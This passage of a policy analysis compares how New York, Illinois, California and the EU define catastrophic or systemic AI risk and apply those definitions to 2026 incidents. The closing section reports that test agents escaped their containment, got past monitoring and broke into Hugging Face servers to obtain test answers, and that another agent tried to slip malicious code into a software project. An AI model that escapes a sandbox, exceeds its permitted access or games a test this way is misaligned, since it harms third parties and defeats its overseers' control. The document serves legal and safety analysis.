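A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if lawmakers then pass a second bill that changes it, called a chapter amendment. In the second week of December 2025, Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its whole text replaced by language almost identical to SB 53's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After ten days of bargaining, she signed the original on December 19. The amendment followed on January 6 and passed its second chamber on March 11, and she signed it on March 27, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

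The original version was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it. San Francisco Public Press (2026) gives the effective date as March 19. Based on those dates, the deployment ban was apparently in effect in New York for about a week.

The sponsors won some concessions, all on procedure. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had occurred, instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed. Safety plans must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" risks, while California's law requires them to describe only how it "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic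 risk.

Lawmakers copied California's finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". New York's original bill had no preamble.

### What New York gained and lost

| | June 2025 text | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, ignoring lost equity value |
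| Event | No limit | A single incident |
| CBRN weapons | Someone creates or uses one | The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | Covered only as a crime | Listed, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by an unsupervised model | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or aiding one | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
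| Evading control | No pathway | A separate pathway |
| Harm through a human actor | Three extra tests | No extra tests |
| Other exclusions | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, and harm alongside other software without a material contribution |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
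| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The lower casualty figure, which New York took from California, is an improvement. A nerve-agent attack that injured 60 people would meet the amended threshold but not the June threshold of 100.

The separate pathway for evading control also helps prosecutors. Under the June text, a prosecutor in a case about an escaped model would have had to work out which crime a human would have committed by doing the same things, which is awkward when the actor is a program. Under the amended text, the prosecutor only has to show that the model evaded control and that the harm was large enough. For weapons, prosecutors no longer have to show that the developer could reasonably have prevented a human attacker's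 actions.

But the amended list of crimes is much shorter. The June version covered arson, kidnapping and manslaughter. The amended version covers them only if the same conduct also amounts to a listed crime or the model has evaded control. The single-incident rule narrows the definition further. The $1.2 billion autonomous fraud described in the section on SB 53 would have met the June threshold whether it counted as one incident or thousands.

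The exclusion for public information also weakens the amended text. If a model guides a novice through a procedure in an old journal article, the only test under the June text is whether the model materially enabled the attack. The amended text excludes the risk because the article was available to anyone.

#### Duties that disappeared

Removing the deployment ban matters more than any change to the definition. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the safeguards aren't ready. Under the June text, releasing the model would probably have been illegal. Under the amended text, the company may release the model if its own framework allows it and the company publishes a summary of the test results. The amended penalty section also doesn't mention injunctions.

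The amendment also removed most of New York's requirements to report incidents before they cause harm. The June text required companies to report stolen weights, failed safety controls and a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour, even when nobody was hurt, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. San Francisco Public Press overlooks that condition when it describes the duty to report stolen weights as unconditional, but the theft of a frontier model by a hostile government would surely have met it. Gounardes' communications director told the newspaper that they had written the provision to close a loophole in California's approach, but the amendment copied that loophole. A model's deception of its developer is now the only kind of incident that companies must report before anyone is harmed.

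The amendment also removed a rule on distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The June text had covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if their developer had also spent over $100 million training frontier models. The rule was meant to cover companies such as DeepSeek, according to the journalist Lapowsky, who first reported Hochul's rewrite in Transformer.

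Lawmakers had also cut independent audits and whistleblower protections from an earlier version of the bill, before Hochul's rewrite, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both among the provisions the amendment removed, but the June text contains neither. Bores said existing labour law already protected most of the whistleblowers concerned.

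Large developers also have some new duties that do not come from California. They must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to restore some early warnings. However, the law gives it no express power to add a danger to the definition.

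### The argument over copying California

Axios reported that AI companies and startups had urged New York to match SB 53 more closely. Tech:NYC, a trade association, had done the same. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Conway also backed Leading the Future, a political action committee that ran advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded the committee.

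Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" and confirmed that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach. His account doesn't establish why Hochul made the change. The bill's supporters had also raised money for her, including nearly $250,000 at one event, and her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said her draft went further than Tech:NYC wanted, since the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language. Lobbying probably made her want a weaker bill, and SB 53, which another Democratic governor had just signed, was a convenient replacement.

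Hochul's first reason, given in her approval message and quoted by Berman and Oberfield, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her second, according to Government Technology, was that she wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Tech:NYC (2025) likewise welcomed the law as a step towards less "patchwork policy".

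The complaint about specificity is partly justified. The June text didn't define an "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards, and the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, objected that developers can't foresee every harmful use of their products. But California's definition also has undefined terms, such as "material", "meaningful" and "expert-level".

The patchwork argument is stronger against differing paperwork requirements than against differing lists of dangers. When two states require the same information in different formats and on different dates, companies do extra work that makes no one safer. But a company facing two lists of dangers can test for everything on both, and SB 53 would not have stopped it from obeying a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. New York nevertheless gave up its own definition of the dangers its law covers while keeping its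 own reporting deadline.

Opponents of the change argued that copying SB 53 would make it the ceiling, when it "was always meant to be a floor", as one of Lapowsky's sources put it. Another saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing it, because the same companies already had the same duties in California. This underrates a second attorney general, who can act if California's does not. But both would enforce the same list of dangers, so the second could not act on a danger the list omits. Bores argued afterwards that the final deal had "moved it beyond SB 53", which is true of its deadlines, fines and oversight.

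### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois legislators considered more than one bill based on California's law. A House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), took its title from that law and proposed a public computing service called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law instead. The Senate passed it on May 21, 2026, and the General Assembly adopted it on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the harms it addressed were not theoretical and compared it to government safeguards for cars and air travel, according to the Daily Herald.

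The enrolled Illinois text, published by the state's General Assembly, defines catastrophic risk in the same words as New York's amended version, with differences only in numbering and typography. Both have the same severity thresholds, pathways and exclusions, and both list the same four crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft.

However, the same words may mean different things in each state. In New York's Penal Law, assault requires an actual injury and can be committed recklessly. In Illinois's Criminal Code, assault means making someone reasonably fear being struck, and injuring them is a separate crime, battery, which SB 315 doesn't list. If an unsupervised model recklessly gave 60 hospital patients harmful doses, a New York prosecutor could argue that this was assault, while an Illinois prosecutor would have a harder time. An Illinois court might well read "assault" more broadly,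 since the catastrophic-risk definition is about serious injuries. The acts don't say whose criminal law applies.

Illinois combined duties from both of the earlier laws:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
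| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on local rules | Rules on managing catastrophic risk | None | All regulation of frontier models |

Omissions from the definition matter more in Illinois than in California because Illinois limits local rules. California leaves cities free to act on harms outside its definition. SB 315, in the version the Illinois General Assembly published after the Senate vote, makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". Chicago probably couldn't pass its own rule for frontier models, even if one caused a harm that the state's definition leaves out.

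SB 315 copies California's protections for staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith. The general act separately protects employees who warn a government agency or a supervisor of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not that danger counts as a catastrophic risk.

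#### What the auditors check

The yearly audit is the first in an American state AI law, according to Wilson Sonsini. A large developer must hire an outside auditor that has no financial interest in the company, and may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

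The audit covers compliance with one section of the act, which requires companies to write and follow a framework, publish assessments when they release a model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and make honest statements. Nearly all these duties concern catastrophic risk as the act defines it. If a company skipped bioweapons tests that it promised in its framework, the auditor should report it. The audit would probably not cover skipped tests for political manipulation, for the same reason that California might not penalize them. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not investigate whether the company concealed an incident, except where the company's framework covers how it will respond to incidents.

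### When the laws take effect

Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's is in force as of December 2026. Illinois delays its framework and audit requirements until January 1, 2028, and a company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins. During 2027, Illinois will require large developers to report critical safety incidents and to summarise the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, but not yet to have a framework. This gap should matter little in practice, because California and New York will require a framework.

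Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the combined effect of the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard". The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) reuses much of the same definition. Evidence about how the definition works outside California will take longer to appear, because New York's first public summary of incidents is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 1, 2029.

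## The EU's systemic-risk list

The European Union adopted its AI Act before any American state had a frontier AI law, and the Act covers a much broader range of dangers. It came into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules for providers of general-purpose models (the companies that place them on the EU market) have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a term broad enough to include discrimination and damage to democracy. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail, but it names only four risks that signatories must assess in every case: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble the pathways in California's law, which has no counterpart to the fourth.

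### A definition without a casualty figure

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, quote the definition of systemic risk from Article 3(65) of the Act. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
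- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the "value chain", the series of companies that build products on a model.

The definition has no minimum number of deaths, monetary threshold or list of pathways. The change of wind that took the nerve-agent attack below the American threshold would not affect whether it met this definition. The Act also defines risk in general by both the probability and the severity of a harm, while the state laws address probability only through the words "foreseeable and material".

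*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain" legal category. The uncertainty is a drawback because a company can't easily tell when an effect on the EU market becomes significant, as it could with a numerical threshold such as 50.

The conditions also favour different dangers. Bioweapons fit the capability condition well, because a weak model gives a novice little help, but they fit the value-chain condition poorly, because an attack needs only one user. Discrimination can spread through the value chain. If a thousand recruitment tools run on the same model, its bias reaches job applicants through all of them. But older and weaker models are biased too, so a strict reading of the capability condition keeps bioweapons on the list and puts discrimination in doubt.

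The Act uses similar language to decide which models it covers. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this category. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact", taking into account factors such as its number of users.

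### The dangers the legislators named

The legislators gave examples in a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret an EU law but imposes no duties of its own. The text in the European Commission's *Recital 110* begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified by the time of the Act:

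- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems in controlling models
- lower barriers to CBRN weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software flaws
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias and discrimination
- disinformation and breaches of privacy
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity

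The recital does not rank these dangers, and discrimination appears in the same sentence as nuclear weapons.

Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, trace nearly all of the recital to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. Caroli was in a good position to know, having helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer. The list also has a lot in common with the White House commitments of July 2023, including the control of physical systems. That item isn't an obvious one to choose independently, so the lists probably have a common source. If so, company commitments influenced the EU's list too, but through international agreements that kept discrimination as a risk alongside weapons.

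### From six compulsory risks to four

The Act left the details to a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose independent experts to lead the drafting. Close to 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part, according to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups.

The experts' first draft came out on November 14, 2024 and the second on December 19, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Under the November draft, signatories were to treat six things as systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The table shows what happened to each, and to two other dangers that critics wanted on the list.

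| Danger | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory, as a separate risk | Compulsory, as part of "loss of human oversight" | No separate entry | A possible cause of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional list | An example for providers to draw on |
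| Privacy | A suggestion | A risk to consider | Optional list | An example for providers to draw on |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | An open question | A risk to consider | Optional list | An example for providers to draw on |

Automated AI research stopped being a separate item on the list in December 2024. The change has limited practical effect because the final text covers the risk that humans lose control of models that create or improve other models. But this means automated research counts only if it involves a loss of control. If a company used an obedient model to triple the pace of its research, its managers could still shut the model down at any time, but new capabilities might appear faster than regulators could deal with them.

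Discrimination stayed on the compulsory list until March 2025. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, included discrimination caused by a model's own tendencies, such as bias in automated decisions that affect large numbers of people. The category excluded deliberate misuse, so it would not have covered an employer who told a model to reject every applicant over fifty.

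#### How the drafters chose

The December draft also gave the criteria behind the list. Some repeated the Act's definition. Others concerned whether the harm would happen fast, set off further harms or be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause it. The rest were practical: major international frameworks had to recognise the risk, providers had to be able to assess it meaningfully, and existing work by providers, scientists or others had to show that somebody could assess at least part of it.

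These practical criteria resemble Anthropic's reasoning in 2023, when it chose dangers it expected to be able to design reasonable tests for. They also link the choice of dangers to existing tests more explicitly than anything in the American drafting history. The criteria favored dangers that companies already tested for, such as help with bioweapons.

But the criteria don't explain why the drafters removed discrimination from the list. The December draft applied the same criteria and kept discrimination, so the drafters evidently thought it was specific enough to high-impact capabilities and that providers could assess it. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) removed it three months later. Its stated main aims were to streamline, clarify and simplify the text, after the previous version received 336 submissions.

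### The four specified risks

The final chapter on safety and security, which the Commission published in July 2025, calls the dangers that companies must consider "specified systemic risks". Their definitions are broader than the pathways in the state laws, mainly because they focus on what a model enables people to do.

The CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks. A provider has to consider, for example, that a laboratory could follow a model's faulty instructions and release a pathogen by mistake. The state laws cover help with creating or releasing a weapon. Under the EU list, a model contributes to the risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the damage they can do. This is a direct test of uplift with no exclusion for public information, so guiding a novice through an old journal article could count.

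Cyber offence means enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. Unlike the cyberattack pathway in the state laws, this definition covers helping human hackers, such as the ransomware gang in the section on SB 1047.

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition doesn't require deaths or property damage. It is clearer than California's "evading the control" because it depends on what people can still do rather than on how the model's conduct is described. An agent that deletes the wrong database is probably still under control, because its operators can stop it. The Code lists possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

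Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". A campaign that used a model to send millions of voters individually tailored lies would fit. A model that posed as a trusted adviser for weeks to change a minister's decision on sanctions would also fit. A chatbot that told voters the wrong polling date by mistake would probably not fit, because the error was not strategic. A chatbot that flattered one lonely user into a ruinous investment would probably not fit either, unless it did the same to a great many people.

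For manipulation, the law seems to have influenced company policy as well as being influenced by it. OpenAI had dropped persuasion and returned to it only in its legal compliance document. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold two months after the final Code, though the timing doesn't prove that the Code was the reason.

### How a provider looks for further risks

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. The process in the Code has three steps:

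1. **Compile a list.** The provider lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It must also take into account past incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and anything relevant from the AI Office.
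2. **Analyse each risk.** The provider checks the three conditions in the Act's definition, which the Code calls essential. It also considers whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, whether it could happen fast, cascade or be hard to reverse, and whether a few people or events could cause disproportionate harm. Finally, it looks at possible sources of the risk, such as a tendency towards bias or the number of people who use the model.
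3. **Decide which risks are systemic.** The four specified risks go forward whatever the provider thinks of them. The others go forward only if the provider concludes that they qualify.

Suppose many recruitment firms use a provider's model to rank job applicants. Discrimination is one of the Code's examples, so the provider has to consider it. Some characteristics of the risk suggest that it is systemic, since the model has a wide reach and rejected applicants may never learn why. But the provider could argue that earlier models showed the same bias, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. If that argument succeeds, the risk fails an essential condition and the process ends, however many applicants the model affects.

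Before releasing a model, the provider has to send the AI Office a report that describes how it looked for further risks and justifies its conclusions about the ones it found. The AI Office can ask why discrimination is missing. The public learns much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Duties for each identified risk

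Most of a provider's duties are the same for every risk on its list, whether or not the Code specified that risk. The provider must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and keep monitoring the model after release. With some exceptions, it must also bring in qualified outside evaluators.

The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it is not, the provider may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. The three state laws have no such rule. In the EU, providers still set their own standard of acceptability, but they must justify it to the AI Office.

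The four specified risks differ formally from any others in how a provider sets that standard. For CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation, the provider must define measurable capability levels, called tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A provider that identified discrimination as a risk, for example, might limit how much more often its model rejects applicants from one group than equally qualified applicants from another.

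METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives example risk tiers for an imaginary developer. A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. It reaches a tier for automated AI research, which METR places under loss of control, if it passes a similar eight-hour test on machine-learning projects or doubles researchers' speed. For CBRN, the template has a tier for chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. It leaves out radiological weapons because they would kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to get. Those omissions might not satisfy the Code, which names all four kinds, and METR warns that its template may not fully comply.

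METR's template begins its manipulation section with a bracketed note that developers should define a measurable tier. Manipulation is harder to measure than hacking, since a test can check whether a model broke into a server but can't so easily check whether it could shift a country's beliefs. Comparing how a model treats two otherwise identical job applications is fairly simple, yet the Code requires a measurable tier for manipulation and not for discrimination. Ease of measurement doesn't explain this difference, though it may have helped some dangers get onto the list.

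### Incidents that signatories must report

The Code's rules on incidents are broader than its list of specified risks. A signatory has to send the AI Office an initial report if its model was directly or indirectly involved in any of the following:

| Incident | Deadline after the signatory learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
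| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

Unlike the state laws, the Code requires companies to report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt. Its health category includes mental health, so it covers some chatbot harms that are far from catastrophic in the American sense.

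The last row also limits what a provider gains by deciding that discrimination isn't a systemic risk. The provider would avoid testing for discrimination before release, but it would still have to report any breach of EU equality law that its model led to. It can only report breaches it knows about, though, and it is less likely to notice bias if it has never tested for it.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

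Civil-society groups objected to the list even while it included discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued in its comments on the November draft that the experts had favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to fundamental rights that already had evidence behind them, though CDT (2024) accepted that severity mattered as well as likelihood. Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing platform, warned in *EU AI Act* that work on the listed categories would probably leave too few resources for risks with better evidence.

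Part of this criticism is out of date, because large-scale hacking by AI was more speculative in 2024 than it has been since OpenAI's announcement about Astra. The point about resources still holds, because a safety team that has to produce tests for four named risks will naturally work on those first.

The protests grew when discrimination was removed from the compulsory list. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT complained that the draft selected neither discrimination nor privacy, although Recital 110 names both. Several organisations objected in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had become voluntary. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, made a similar complaint about fundamental rights as a whole.

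#### The negotiators' letter

Eight people who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen. They included Brando Benifei, who led the work in the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who represented the member states' governments. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, wrote that making these risks voluntary "was never the intention" of their deal. In their view, the drafters had confused the test for which models the Act covers with the test for which risks a provider must assess. High-impact capabilities are one way a model can come under the Act. Its provider must then assess all the model's systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights as well as public safety.

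The Act's wording only partly supports this argument. Article 3(65) makes the capability condition part of the definition of a systemic risk, not only a rule for choosing models. The negotiators' memories of what they intended are also weaker evidence than the text they agreed on.

Their best textual support is the Commission's power to designate a model because of its impact. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1. Its makers say it used too little compute to qualify automatically, but the AI Office could still designate it, partly because of how many people use it. It would be odd to bring a model under the rules because of its reach and then let the provider ignore the harms that its reach makes worse.

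Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also make the practical argument that often only the provider can check and clean training data, because most of it is closed. Outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of training data, because anybody could search it. Providers' access to their own data is a good reason to give them the duty, but it doesn't show that the danger is specific to the most advanced models, since image generators well behind the frontier can produce such material too.

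#### What the developers wanted

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed "pressure from corporate interests" for the change. They reported that a workshop participant had spoken of reducing the requirements on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The remark shows that the burden on companies was discussed, but not that a developer asked the drafters to remove discrimination from the list.

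*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, opens with the complaint that parts of the draft were too complex, inflexible or "beyond AI Act requirements". It argues that these parts would use up limited risk-management resources without a clear benefit. That reasoning would favour less paperwork as much as a short list of risks. Developers had a financial motive to want fewer compulsory tests, but the evidence that they lobbied for this cut to the list is weak.

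#### The drafters' reasons

In a July 2025 statement, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said a "core component" of systemic risk is that the danger is specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Because hundreds of models were likely to pass the compute threshold within a few years, they wanted the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

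On this view, bias in older models is a reason not to treat discrimination as systemic. The drafters could add that bias depends heavily on how an employer or bank uses a model, and that the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. These are reasonable grounds for giving discrimination a lower priority in a code for model developers.

But manipulation is open to the same objection. People used much weaker models to write propaganda, and the drafters still made manipulation compulsory, presumably because a more capable model is more persuasive and can tailor its messages to each person. A similar argument could be made for discrimination. An employer is more likely to let a model reject applicants without review if the model is very capable, so the scale of the harm increases with capability even if the bias itself doesn't.

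The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. Signatories must now consider discrimination, privacy and the other disputed dangers when they look for further risks, and must explain their conclusions to the AI Office. The search is therefore no longer optional, but counting a danger as a systemic risk still largely is, because the provider makes the first decision and saves money if it decides the danger doesn't count.

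### A voluntary code and a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary. ALLAI, an AI policy organisation that contributed to the drafting, describes the Code in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) as the "default and straightforward means" of showing compliance with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign is still legally required to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and must show in some other way that it has done so.

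The final text of the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, although Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues wrote that developers who follow it enjoy a "presumption of compliance". In the March draft, Oliver and colleagues stated more explicitly that providers are still responsible for assessing and mitigating a systemic risk if the Code has no specific measure for it.

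In principle, then, the Commission could act against a signatory that followed the Code's process and wrongly ruled out discrimination. It would have to show that the danger met every condition in Article 3(65), including the capability condition, which the Code reads strictly. The provider could answer that it had used a process the Commission had published. Such a case would be hard to win, but no similar case is possible under the state laws, because their lists don't include discrimination.

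The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

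Outsiders can't easily tell whether any signatory has identified a fifth systemic risk, because the full reports go to the AI Office. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies on manipulation aren't evidence of one, since the Code already requires signatories to cover manipulation. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies low scores for seeking out unknown risks, which is some reason to doubt that any signatory has found one. If signatories followed METR's template, the answer would be public. The template's imaginary developer uses its model cards, the documents that accompany a release, to explain which further risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. The Code requires at most a high-level public summary of the results, which need not mention risks that the provider considered and ruled out.

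## AI incidents of 2026 tested against the legal wording

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and three events that year tested different parts of its definition of catastrophic risk. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Later that month, a British government institute found that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and hijacked an AI tool in the process.

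The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition but don't take effect until January 2027, so applying them to the 2026 incidents is hypothetical. Applying California's law to the British incident is also partly hypothetical, because the law may not cover a test in another country. The table shows the likely results.

| | Hugging Face attack | British test | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|---|
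| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses | No | No | Yes |
| Listed pathway | Cyberattack and evading control | Attempted cyberattack | Probably none |
| No meaningful human oversight | Met | Probably met | Not met, because people ran the theft |
| Material contribution by the model | Yes | Yes, if harm had followed | Unclear |
| Frontier model | Probably | Probably | Unknown |
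| Critical safety incident | Only if the deception clause applies | Probably not | Probably not |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to seal them off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model of comparable scale. Many copies of both were working as agents, taking long series of actions without a person approving each one.

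The agents found flaws in a service they used to install software, reached the internet through it and turned the service into a message board. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. Between July 10 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Most already had the right answer to their task but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they got it.

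OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. Engineers closed the gaps they knew about, and testing resumed on July 7.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

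### Why the attack falls short of the definition

The attack fits two of California's pathways. It was a cyberattack, and the agents evaded their developer's control by getting around the barriers meant to contain them. OpenAI's staff looked at some of the agents' activity in June, but the company lists the attack among "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI would also gain little by arguing that this review counted as supervision, because that would mean its employees had supervised a break-in at another company.

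The cyberattack pathway doesn't require a crime, so the agents' intentions don't matter. They would matter more if a prosecutor relied on theft instead, and the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI published in part, would be useful evidence. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and took part anyway, while others refused to join because they considered it unethical.

The models probably count as frontier models, although OpenAI, in its account, describes the research model's scale only by comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and doesn't state how many operations it used to train the model. The company's decision not to release the research model makes no difference, because the definition depends on training compute. Material contribution is also easy to show, since the models carried out the whole attack.

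The attack does not meet the act's severity threshold, because it injured nobody and nothing in OpenAI's accounts of it suggests losses near $1 billion. Private code and data are intangible property, which the act covers, but Hugging Face still had its copies. A court would have to decide whether copying counts as "damage" or "loss" and, if so, how large the damage or loss was in dollars.

SB 53 required OpenAI to plan for an event like this, because a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including those that arise when a model circumvents oversight. But after agents escaped and attacked somebody, the duty to report it depended mainly on whether they had hurt anyone.

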